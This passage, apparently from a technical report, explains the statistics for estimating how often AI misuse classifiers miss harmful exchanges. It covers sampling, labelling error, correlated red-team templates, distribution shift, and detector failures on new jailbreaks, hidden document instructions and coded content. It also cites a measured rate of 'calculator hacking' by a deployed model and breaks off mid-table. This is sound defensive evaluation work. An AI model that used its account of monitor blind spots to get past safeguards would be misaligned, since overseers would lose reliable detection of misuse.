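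The weights are valid only if the chance of review depends on things the operator has recorded, such as the score. Reviewing the exchanges that users report breaks this condition, since someone who wants help with a weapon won't report a helpful answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between user reports and the actual prevalence of prohibited content on the image-sharing platform Pinterest. The operator therefore has to choose unflagged cases at random, as the airport behaviour study tried to do with passengers.

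### Random samples of unflagged traffic

Suppose instead that all 3,000 sampled unflagged exchanges are harmless. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of the 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, or about 10,000. The classifier caught 500, so the operator can say only that recall is at least 500/10,500, or about 5%.

To show a recall of at least 90%, the operator must establish that the classifier missed no more than 56 harmful exchanges, or 5.6 per million unflagged exchanges. By the rule of three, this requires reviewing about 540,000 unflagged exchanges and finding none harmful.

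| Recall to show at 95% confidence | Misses allowed for 500 caught | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 3,200 |
| 50% | 500 | 60,000 |
| 80% | 125 | 240,000 |
| 90% | 56 | 540,000 |
| 95% | 26 | 1.1 million |

Even a good classifier will often fail such a test. If its true recall is 95%, the unflagged traffic contains 26 harmful exchanges, and a random sample of 540,000 exchanges from that traffic has only about a 24% chance of including none of them. If three of the sampled exchanges are harmful, the best estimate of recall is 90%, but the lower bound is 78%.

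In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed 600 of the conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the model's verdicts. They found six that showed such signs, and the model had flagged all six. The 95% interval for the model's recall is therefore 54% to 100%.

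Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations that needed a response, and Stamatis and colleagues put a 95% upper bound of 0.5% on what they call its population-level false-negative rate. They calculated that bound over all 600 conversations, including 594 in which there was nothing to miss. It limits how often a randomly chosen conversation is a failure, which is useful for estimating total harm. For the miss rate among conversations that needed a response, the upper bound is 39%, because there were only six of them. Since about 1% of conversations showed signs of risk, failures in 0.5% of all conversations would mean failures in about half of those that showed risk.

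An operator with a two-stage system can check the first stage without human labels by sending a random sample of traffic straight to the second. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with the AI model Claude might disempower users, did this with 5,000 conversations. The first stage, a small model, excluded 78% of the conversations, including 12% of those in which the full classifiers in the second stage found moderate or severe signs of a problem. This check can't detect cases that both stages miss.

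### Using scores to choose what to review

Random sampling wastes most labels on obviously harmless exchanges. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, looked for a method that needs fewer labels because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall, since a simple keyword filter in their tests was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of toxic comments. To estimate recall, they measure the prevalence of violations among the content the filter left up. Getting within 20% of the true prevalence with 95% confidence takes about 9,500 random labels if the prevalence is 1% and 96,000 if it is 0.1%. At 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives 9.6 million.

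Their remedy is stratified sampling. A second classifier scores the unflagged content, the analyst divides it into groups (strata) by score, and reviewers label a random sample from each group. If group h contains N_h of the N items and a share p_h of its sample is harmful, the estimated prevalence and its variance are

estimate = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h,

variance ≈ Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h,

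where n_h is the number of labels in the group. The variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so larger groups and groups with more harm get more labels.

Suppose the misuse classifier missed 100 harmful exchanges, and 90 of them are among the 100,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. With 100,000 uniformly random labels, the estimated number of misses has a standard error of about 100, which makes the estimate almost useless. Stratifying by score and allocating the same number of labels optimally reduces the standard error to about 40. Random sampling would need about six times as many labels to match that. Roughly three-quarters of the labels still go to the lower-scoring exchanges, because there are so many of them that even ten misses among them add a lot of uncertainty.

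Wei and colleagues measured smaller savings. They estimated the prevalence of personal attacks in six Reddit communities, where between 1.5% and 7% of visible comments were attacks. Stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The best allocation depends on rates that are unknown in advance, so they estimated those rates from 50 pilot labels in each of eight equal groups. This works at a prevalence of a few per cent, but at 1 in 100,000 the 400 pilot labels would almost certainly contain no positives and would not help decide which groups to label more heavily.

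Importance sampling uses the score without dividing traffic into groups. Each draw picks exchange i with a probability q_i that rises with its score, and the analyst divides each harmful exchange found by its probability:

estimated number of harmful exchanges = (1/n) × Σ z_i / q_i,

where the sum runs over the n draws and z_i is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if not. An exchange with ten times the average chance of selection counts a tenth as much as it would in a uniform sample. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the score is poor, provided that every harmful exchange has some chance of selection. If there are M harmful exchanges in total, the variance is

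(1/n) × (Σ 1/q_i − M²),

with the sum now over all the harmful exchanges. A harmful exchange with a very small q_i can dominate this sum.

Dobi and colleagues have used importance sampling at Pinterest every day for over a year. They set each item's chance of selection by multiplying its views by a risk score from the platform's safety models. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample to between 6 and 11 times the share from sampling by views alone. In simulations, using the score itself narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and using its square narrowed it by about another 15%. Using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated each estimate, even though 20% of the sampled items were violations.

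*Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers when one class is very rare, considers stratified sampling less effective than importance sampling at reducing variance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They allocate labels to each group in proportion to its size, use scores to choose items within the group, and add up the reweighted results. The table shows how many labels on randomly chosen items one label from each method was worth when they estimated a classifier's overall error rate.

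| Data | True error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Private company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer records | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Combining importance sampling with strata is the safest choice when nobody knows how good the score is. On the breast cancer records, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better. However, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats stratified sampling only if the scores reduce variance on average across the groups. In one test on small images of digits, each label was worth 3.4 random labels with importance sampling alone and only 2.2 with the combination. All of these error rates are hundreds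 of times higher than the prevalence of misuse in the examples here.

### Harm that the score does not detect

All of these savings depend on harmful exchanges having higher scores than most harmless ones. Suppose a classifier missed 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million total exchanges. Fifty are near misses with high scores, and importance sampling selects them at 20 times the average rate. The other 50 are in a code that the scoring model can't read, so it gives them very low scores, and importance sampling selects them at a tenth of the average rate.

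With 100,000 labels, reviewers can expect to find about ten of the near misses, each representing five exchanges, but they have only a 5% chance of finding any of the coded exchanges. In about 95% of samples, the estimate is therefore around 50 misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 80. In the rest, a single coded exchange adds 1,000 to the estimate. The estimate averages exactly 100, the true number, over many samples, but an operator who draws one sample will probably get an answer that looks precise and is about half that. The true standard error is about 220, more than twice that of uniform sampling.

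Dobi and colleagues tested deteriorated scores and found that the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the intervals widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration. This is good evidence that a noisier score does little harm. However, even in the severe case, violations scored higher on average than other items, so the test did not cover a type of violation that the score ranks below ordinary content.

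A score also can't lower the bound on missed harmful exchanges that an operator can guarantee when reviewers find none in the sample. In the worst case, all the missed exchanges are in the part of the traffic that reviewers sampled most thinly. If reviewers label 100,000 exchanges sampled uniformly from the unflagged traffic and find no harmful ones, the operator can guarantee that the classifier missed at most about 300. The stratified plan that reduced the standard error to 40 can only guarantee a bound of about 390, because it samples the low-scoring group less densely. Uniform sampling gives the lowest guaranteed bound for a fixed number of labels, so an operator can't show 90% recall with fewer than 540,000 reviews without trusting the score.

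One compromise is to use half of the labels on a uniform sample and choose the rest by score. If the sample contains no harmful exchanges, the guaranteed bound is then at most twice what uniform sampling alone would give. Any harmful exchange that is found counts at most twice as much in the estimate as it would under uniform sampling. It also helps to take the scores from a different model, since a classifier gives its lowest scores to the exchanges it misses most badly.

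### Labelling error

Language models have made very large samples affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that their models label more than a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But every bound so far depends on the labels being correct, and when harm is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases even if reviewers have a low false-positive rate.

Suppose a reviewer, human or machine, wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million reviews will produce at most 100 correct positives and about 10,000 false ones, so the measured prevalence will be about 100 times too high. The reviewer would also mark about 540 of the 540,000 exchanges in the earlier example as harmful, even if all were harmless.

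Experts can check those 540 by hand. Correcting for harmful exchanges that the reviewer missed is harder, because they are scattered among the other 539,460. If the reviewer recognises 80% of harmful exchanges, the operator needs 675,000 reviews instead of 540,000, and if it recognises only 20%, the operator needs 2.7 million. The reviewer's recall rate must also hold for harm that the classifier missed, and a language model may well do poorly on the same exchanges.

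Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for labelling error in 1978. If the true prevalence is θ, the reviewer's recall is r and its false-positive rate is f, the reviewer will mark a share

m = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

of all cases. Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

The correction works well for common events. If a reviewer with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate marks 22% of cases, the corrected prevalence is (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 20%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction fails completely if recall equals the false-positive rate, because the reviewer is then as likely to mark a harmless case as a harmful one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that it is also unstable when the two rates are close.

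With rare events, it is unstable even if the reviewer is good. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected prevalence as

[Var(m) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)] / (r − f)².

When θ is tiny, uncertainty about r hardly affects the corrected estimate, but uncertainty about f carries over almost in full. Suppose the operator reviews 100,000 exchanges and estimates f from 10,000 others known to be harmless. If f is 0.1%, r is 90% and the true prevalence is 0.001%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.037%, which is 37 times the prevalence. The operator would need about 50 million known harmless exchanges to reduce f's contribution to the standard error to half the prevalence.

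The corrected prevalence is negative whenever m is below the estimate of f, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. In this example, that would happen nearly half the time, and an operator who rounds negative results up to zero would then report no harm. The usual intervals don't solve the problem. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* explains that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation, while several alternatives treat r and f as known.

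*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked AI agents handling transactions for customers. In one batch the model reported no defects, so no reweighting of its verdicts could recover the true rate. Even when it did report defects, its recall was so low that a reported rate of 10% implied a true rate between 29% and 56%.

The error rates used in the correction must also be measured on the same mix of cases as the traffic. Dobi and colleagues estimate them on random subsamples of the daily sample, because convenient test sets may contain easier or harder items than the traffic does. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction only when false positives could make up about a tenth of it. Human labels also contain errors. In their tests on one policy area, a majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points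 lower than a single human reviewer's, so the human's rate must have been at least 2.7%. The models' recall was 5 percentage points lower than the human's.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to use imperfect labels from a model. The model labels a large sample, humans label a small random one, and the analyst uses the small sample to correct the model's average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

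λ × (average model label in the large sample) + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the small sample.

The number λ controls how much weight the model gets. With λ set to 1, the estimate is the model's measured rate plus its average error on the human-labelled cases. With λ set to 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. If the human labels are right, the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model is biased.

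A human-labelled sample can also provide estimates of r and f for the Rogan–Gladen correction, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. The estimate of r divides by the number of positive cases in that sample. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case r can't be estimated. Prediction-powered inference avoids that division, but it can't supply information that the human sample lacks.

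The saving depends on how closely the model's labels agree with the human labels. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) cites work on the critical role of their correlation, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that uninformative predictions bring no saving. With the best λ and unlimited model labels, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what the human labels alone would give, where ρ is the correlation. For rare events, ρ² is roughly the model's recall times its precision.

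At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 0.9%, so it would save less than 1% of the human labels. If its false-positive rate were 0.001%, its precision would be 47% and it would save about 43% of the labels. Most of the benefit for rare harm therefore has to come from reducing the model's false-positive rate.

Active methods use the model's uncertainty to choose which cases humans label. They then reweight the results as importance sampling does, and are equally vulnerable to a model that is confidently wrong about one kind of harm. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) adds confidence sequences, which stay valid even if reviewers check the results as they come in and use them to decide when to stop.

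### Published prevalence estimates

Meta publishes estimates of how often people see prohibited content on Facebook and Instagram. Its staff review a sample of content views and divide the estimated number of violating views by the estimated total. For some kinds of violation, they sample more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in groups rather than the main feed. Two people may review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta gives a 95% range for the more common violations. For very rare ones it gives only an upper limit, because its samples contain too few of them for a precise estimate.

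Meta's example of such a limit is 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or 4 views in 10,000. A uniform sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would be enough to support it. A limit of 0.04% still allows up to 400,000 violating views in a billion.

These figures measure the harm that remains after moderation, so they include what the detectors missed. Wei and colleagues describe how to turn a prevalence estimate like this into recall by comparing removed violations with those still visible. However, Meta counts views, and nobody knows how many views a removed post would have had. The estimates also leave out private messages and cover the parts of the two platforms that account for more than 90% of views.

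YouTube uses a similar measure, the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, reviewers judge a sample of video views, and the rate excludes spam. An academic Google hired to assess the method called it "thoroughly sensible", according to Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). Changes in the rate can be hard to interpret, though. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in 2025 to stricter rules on gambling content.

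AI developers have started to publish similar figures. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week (EMARKETER, *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*). It cautioned that rare conversations about mental health are hard to detect and measure. If its method wrongly counted 1 user in 2,000 each week, a third of the users in that estimate would be false positives.

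*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study, describes its sampling in more detail. The researchers measured how often ChatGPT itself misbehaved, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of the model. They sampled uniformly from eligible traffic and had another model label the last response in each conversation. GPT-5.4 showed one kind of misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. Before looking at the measured rate, they had predicted 1.7 per 100,000 by replaying earlier conversations with the new model, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

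If the labelling model marked only 1.7 of every 100,000 replayed responses, its false-positive rate on them was probably not much above 0.002%, because its false alarms cannot outnumber the responses it marked. The predicted rate gives no comparable limit on how much misbehaviour the model missed. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software, so their rates may not apply to these.

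## Correlated trials and tests unlike real use

Every bound so far assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases the detector will meet in use. Tests of misuse classifiers often break both assumptions, because testers write many prompts from a few templates and don't know what real attackers will try. The bound usually still holds, but only for a narrower range of cases than the testers wanted to cover.

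### Prompts from the same template

Suppose a detector catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test, and the testers made them by filling each of 12 templates with 25 different requests. If the prompts are independent, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%. If the detector reacts only to the template, it catches or misses all 25 prompts from a template together, so the test has only 12 independent trials and the exact bound is 22%.

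Most tests fall somewhere in between. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups, which here are templates. It is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if it decides everything. With m trials in each group, the variance of the observed error rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

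To derive the formula, suppose each result has variance v, so the sum of m independent results has variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and dividing the total by mv gives the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.1 in the example, the design effect is 3.4, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3.4%.

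Measured correlations vary widely, and 0.1 is fairly low. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied the people that language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions generated from each rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.9, so more than 5,000 questions gave as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error widened from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

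Attack templates can be just as uneven. *False Floors* (2026) reports flag rates for 300 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made from five templates. The rates correspond to flags on 70 of 70 attacks, 20 of 20, 99 of 100, 9 of 20 and 6 of 90. These counts give a correlation of about 0.86 between attacks from the same template, so the 300 attacks carry about as much information as six independent ones. The templates also covered different subjects, so wording may not be the only cause of the differences.

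If the 25 requests in each template are independent draws, 1% is still a valid bound on the detector's average miss rate for new requests in the same 12 templates. The higher figures apply to templates that the testers could have written but didn't. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction for texts by different authors, where an analyst has to decide whether those authors are the only ones who matter or a sample of a larger group. Attackers can write their own templates, so for misuse the 12 are at best a sample.

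### Why the effective sample size is only a shortcut

The design effect describes a variance, but a bound after a clean test depends on the probability of seeing no errors at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore calls it a heuristic to put the effective sample size into a binomial formula, and recommends a beta-binomial model. This model gives each template its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average miss rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that the detector catches all m prompts from one template is

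b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

Raising this to the 12th power gives the chance of a clean test. Setting that chance to 5%, with ρ at 0.1, gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the average miss rate, well below the shortcut's 3.4%. But this bound assumes a beta distribution. The correlation can also be 0.1 if the detector misses nothing on some templates and about 13% of prompts from all the others, and the bound is then 2.9%. The shortcut is cautious in both cases, but the correlation alone doesn't determine the bound.

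A more serious difficulty is that a test with no misses gives no information about ρ, because there are no misses to check for clustering. Testers have to take a value from another test in which the detector did make errors, or report the bound for a range of values. They should also calculate the correlation separately for positives and negatives. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling the two makes an accurate model look highly correlated because it gives different answers to the two kinds of case.

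The cluster bootstrap does not require choosing a distribution. It draws 12 templates at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, keeps all their prompts and calculates the miss rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the bound from the spread of the results. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the prompts within each chosen template. If the test had no misses, every redrawn sample has none either, so the bound is 0%, the same failure as the Wald interval's.

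Anglin fixes this by adding an imaginary group with one success and one failure. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap then contained the true rate 91.7% of the time, and those from the hierarchical bootstrap 94.7% of the time. An Agresti–Coull interval based on the effective sample size, with a further correction for the small number of people, did equally well. The shortcut can therefore work when the data contain enough errors to estimate the correlation.

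Analysts can also adjust the standard error directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors as a sliding scale between treating every question as independent and treating each group as one observation. These standard errors are also zero after a test with no errors, and they tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, significance tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

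It is better to prevent the problem by writing more templates. With 12 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 120, however many prompts the testers write. Spreading the same 300 prompts over 60 templates raises the effective sample size from 88 to 214 and lowers the approximate bound from 3.4% to 1.4%.

### Four prompts or 1,640 responses

Running each prompt several times also produces correlated trials, and it makes it easy to confuse whether the unit is the prompt or the run. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The example counts harmful responses instead of detector misses, but the statistics are the same. On 4 of 328 held-out prompts, Claude 2 gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompt is the unit, the observed rate is 1.2%, with a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

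But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the rate per response is closer to what users would experience. The card does not give the number of harmful responses. It reports only that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, and the observed rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

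Treating the data as 4 events in 1,640 trials would give an upper bound of about 0.56%, but this mixes a count of prompts with a count of responses. The one-sided upper bound per prompt, 2.8%, also holds per response, because five responses are at least as likely to include a harmful one as a single response is to be harmful. It may be much higher than necessary for single responses, but the size of the excess can't be calculated without the missing count of harmful responses.

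Kaur examined nine such documents from AI developers. Only one result in them included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none included the information needed to correct for correlation. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt as a trial when a tester adapts it to the previous reply, because the whole campaign is then one trial.

### Why a clean test says nothing about a different mix

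Suppose a detector misses every harmful request in one language, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 90% of real attacks. The detector has a 97% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a miss, yet it will miss at least 90% of attacks in use. The 1% bound is correct for the test's mix of prompts, but it does not limit the miss rate on the real mix. Kaur shows that such an example can be built for a test of any size with no misses, so applying a bound from one mix to another always requires an assumption that links them.

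The simplest such assumption limits how much the mix can change. Suppose no kind of positive is more than B times as common in use as in the test. Let q(x) be the share of test positives that are of kind x, p(x) the share in use, and m(x) the detector's miss rate on that kind. Then

miss rate in use = Σ p(x) × m(x) ≤ Σ B × q(x) × m(x) = B × miss rate on the test's mix.

The inequality holds because p(x) is at most B × q(x) for every kind and m(x) is never negative. With B = 5, 300 clean trials support a bound of 5% in use, and a 1% bound takes 1,497 clean trials instead of the 299 needed when B = 1. If B is 100 or more, 300 clean trials give no useful bound.

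The proof also assumes that the detector misses each kind equally often in the test and in use. This may be false for a broad kind such as "requests in French", since real attackers may write French requests that are harder to detect than the testers' were. Narrower kinds make the assumption safer, but they also make it more likely that one of them is far more common in use than in the test, which raises B.

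If the test leaves out some kind of positive, no finite B works. Testers can still get a bound if they assume a cap on the share of such cases. With B = 5 and at most 2% of attacks of an untested kind, the bound after 300 clean trials is 5% + 2% = 7%. Adding the full 2% allows for the detector missing every attack of the untested kind. The cap has to come from knowledge of the attackers, because the trials contain no evidence about it.

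B can be large even when nobody is targeting a particular detector. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) followed a malware detector over 14 months of data. The share of a month's malware that came from families absent from the detector's training grew from 1.3% to 18%, a factor of about 14.

For attacks on AI models, outsiders have little basis for estimating B. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a common measure of word overlap, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't resemble ordinary traffic, but only their resemblance to real attacks matters for the miss rate. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

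### Attackers choose the worst category

A fixed B makes more sense for accidents than for attacks. Where a fire starts doesn't depend on how well the smoke alarm works there, but attackers look for weak spots, like a smuggler who favours the material a radiation portal tends to miss. For attacks, the relevant figure is therefore the miss rate for the type of threat the detector misses most often, not the average miss rate.

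Suppose the 300 clean trials are independent and cover ten types of attack, with 30 trials of each.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Average over the ten types | 1.0% |
| One type, named in advance | 9.5% |
| Ten separate bounds that all hold together | 16% |

The 9.5% is the exact upper bound on the error rate for one type after 30 trials without an error. To have 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, testers divide the 5% risk equally among the types, as developers do when choosing among many classifiers. Each type then has a 0.5% risk, which raises its bound to 1 − 0.005^(1/30), or about 16%.

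Testers can avoid this correction by committing in advance to an all-or-nothing claim. If all ten runs are clean, they state that no type has a miss rate above 9.5%. Otherwise, they make no claim. If any type has a higher rate, that type has less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that all ten runs are clean is also below 5%. But a single miss in 300 trials leaves the testers with no claim about the worst type.

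Under this plan, a 1% bound on the worst type takes 299 clean trials of each type, or 2,990 in total, and every further type adds another 299. Grouping similar attacks into fewer types reduces the number of trials, but it can hide a higher error rate on some attacks within a group. The bound covers only the types on the list.

*False Floors* reports that 96 of the 300 attacks across all five templates went unflagged (32%), but for the worst template, 84 of 90 did (93%). That template was also the only one whose attacks succeeded, in 88% of attempts, so an attacker would have had good reason to choose it.

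### How far miss rates have moved

Recent studies have measured how detectors perform on unfamiliar attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text, then repeated the training with each collection left out in turn. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and tracked its performance for nine more months. These two studies give the cleanest comparisons because each used the same kind of detector throughout.

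Two other papers tested detectors that anyone can download. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten detectors on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used direct prompts to set the thresholds of three detectors, then kept those thresholds for other kinds of attack, including instructions hidden in documents that a model is asked to read.

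| Detector | More familiar cases | Miss rate | Less familiar cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Fomin) | Mosscap attacks, with others from Mosscap in training | 0.5% | Mosscap attacks, with none in training | 20.6% |
| Jailbreak detector (Piet and colleagues) | Soon after training | 0.2% | Nine months later | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Young) | About 800 public harmful prompts | 9–10% | 135 new harmful prompts | 64–71% |
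| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Biswas) | 4 misses in 396 jailbreaks | 1.0% | 104 misses in 150 hidden instructions | 69% |
| Malware detector (*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*) | Known families | 1–3% | New families | 4–30% |

Young reports accuracy on the new prompts with ten harmless ones included, so the published figures give only ranges for Qwen3Guard's miss rates.

Chance explains very little of these differences. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret password, has a test set of 27,728 attacks. The 95% upper bound on the probe's miss rate on that set is about 0.6%, yet the rate was more than 30 times higher when Fomin left Mosscap out of training. The two rates come from different samples of Mosscap, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

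The size of the change is hard to predict. Across left-out collections made up entirely of attacks, the probe's miss rate ranged from 1% to 57%. The 1% rate was on InjecAgent, where a probe built the same way on a smaller model missed every attack. An operator therefore can't allow for unfamiliar attacks by multiplying every bound by a standard safety factor.

The gap may arise because a classifier can learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time. If every text in a collection is an attack, recognising the collection's style is enough to score well on it. But Fomin doesn't claim that this causes the gap, since removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular collections barely changed the results.

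False-positive rates also change with the data. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts, but the three detectors flagged between 3% and 40% of harmless documents. In Fomin's study, the false-positive rate on company emails from Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the training data contained no Enron emails.

The largest increases warrant some caution. Young wrote the new prompts to disguise their intent, so they are probably harder as well as newer. Some contain nothing openly harmful, such as one from a supposed vendor asking how to access a company's vendor database. Qwen3Guard-8B also had the largest fall in accuracy, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which was poor on both sets, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. At Biswas's thresholds, the detectors already missed more than half of the direct attacks, so hidden instructions were not their only weakness.

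Correlation affects these studies as well. Of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*, 3,000 are random draws from only 76 templates, each paired with a different harmful request. The rise to 5.5% could come from a few templates that became popular late in 2023. Young's results for attacks phrased in business language rest on 28 prompts, and testing them on ten detectors doesn't produce 280 independent trials.

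None of the four studies of AI attacks measured the private classifiers that large AI companies run. Young left out commercial systems because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. The companies may train their classifiers on a wider range of attacks and update them more often, so their miss rates could change less.

Frequent retraining helps when attacks change gradually. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, the miss rate fell from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, and they expect the method to fail against a completely new technique. In the malware study, monthly retraining cut the miss rate in the last two months from 3.8% to 0.5%. But each retraining produces a new detector, and an operator who retrains every week has only a week to test each version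 before the next one replaces it.

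## Red-team trials of classifiers that screen for AI misuse

The studies of unfamiliar attacks left out the private classifiers that large AI companies run, so most public evidence about these classifiers comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has published vulnerability counts for four versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, named after the written rules, or constitution, used to generate their training data. The counts are small enough that the methods for rare errors apply directly, but which error rate they measure is less clear.

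### Thirteen vulnerabilities against one

Anthropic introduced the first generation of its classifiers in 2025, after red-teamers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. Its summary of the later work reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and that they blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have worked. The 4.4% is a share of all attempts, including the 14% that failed even without the classifiers. Of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the classifiers let through 4.4/86, or 5.1%, and so blocked about 95%. The summary gives no counts, so readers can't put a bound on either figure. With 1,000 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the 4.4% would be about 5.6%. Anthropic also ran a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, and one participant's universal jailbreak got through.

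Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems in bounty programmes. The first was their own version of the older design, in which one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the response. The second was a single exchange classifier, which reads the response in the context of the prompt. The third was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The fourth, the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with a linear probe.

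Participants looked for a strategy that would make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted only if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

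| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Exact 95% interval | One-sided p-value against the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | |
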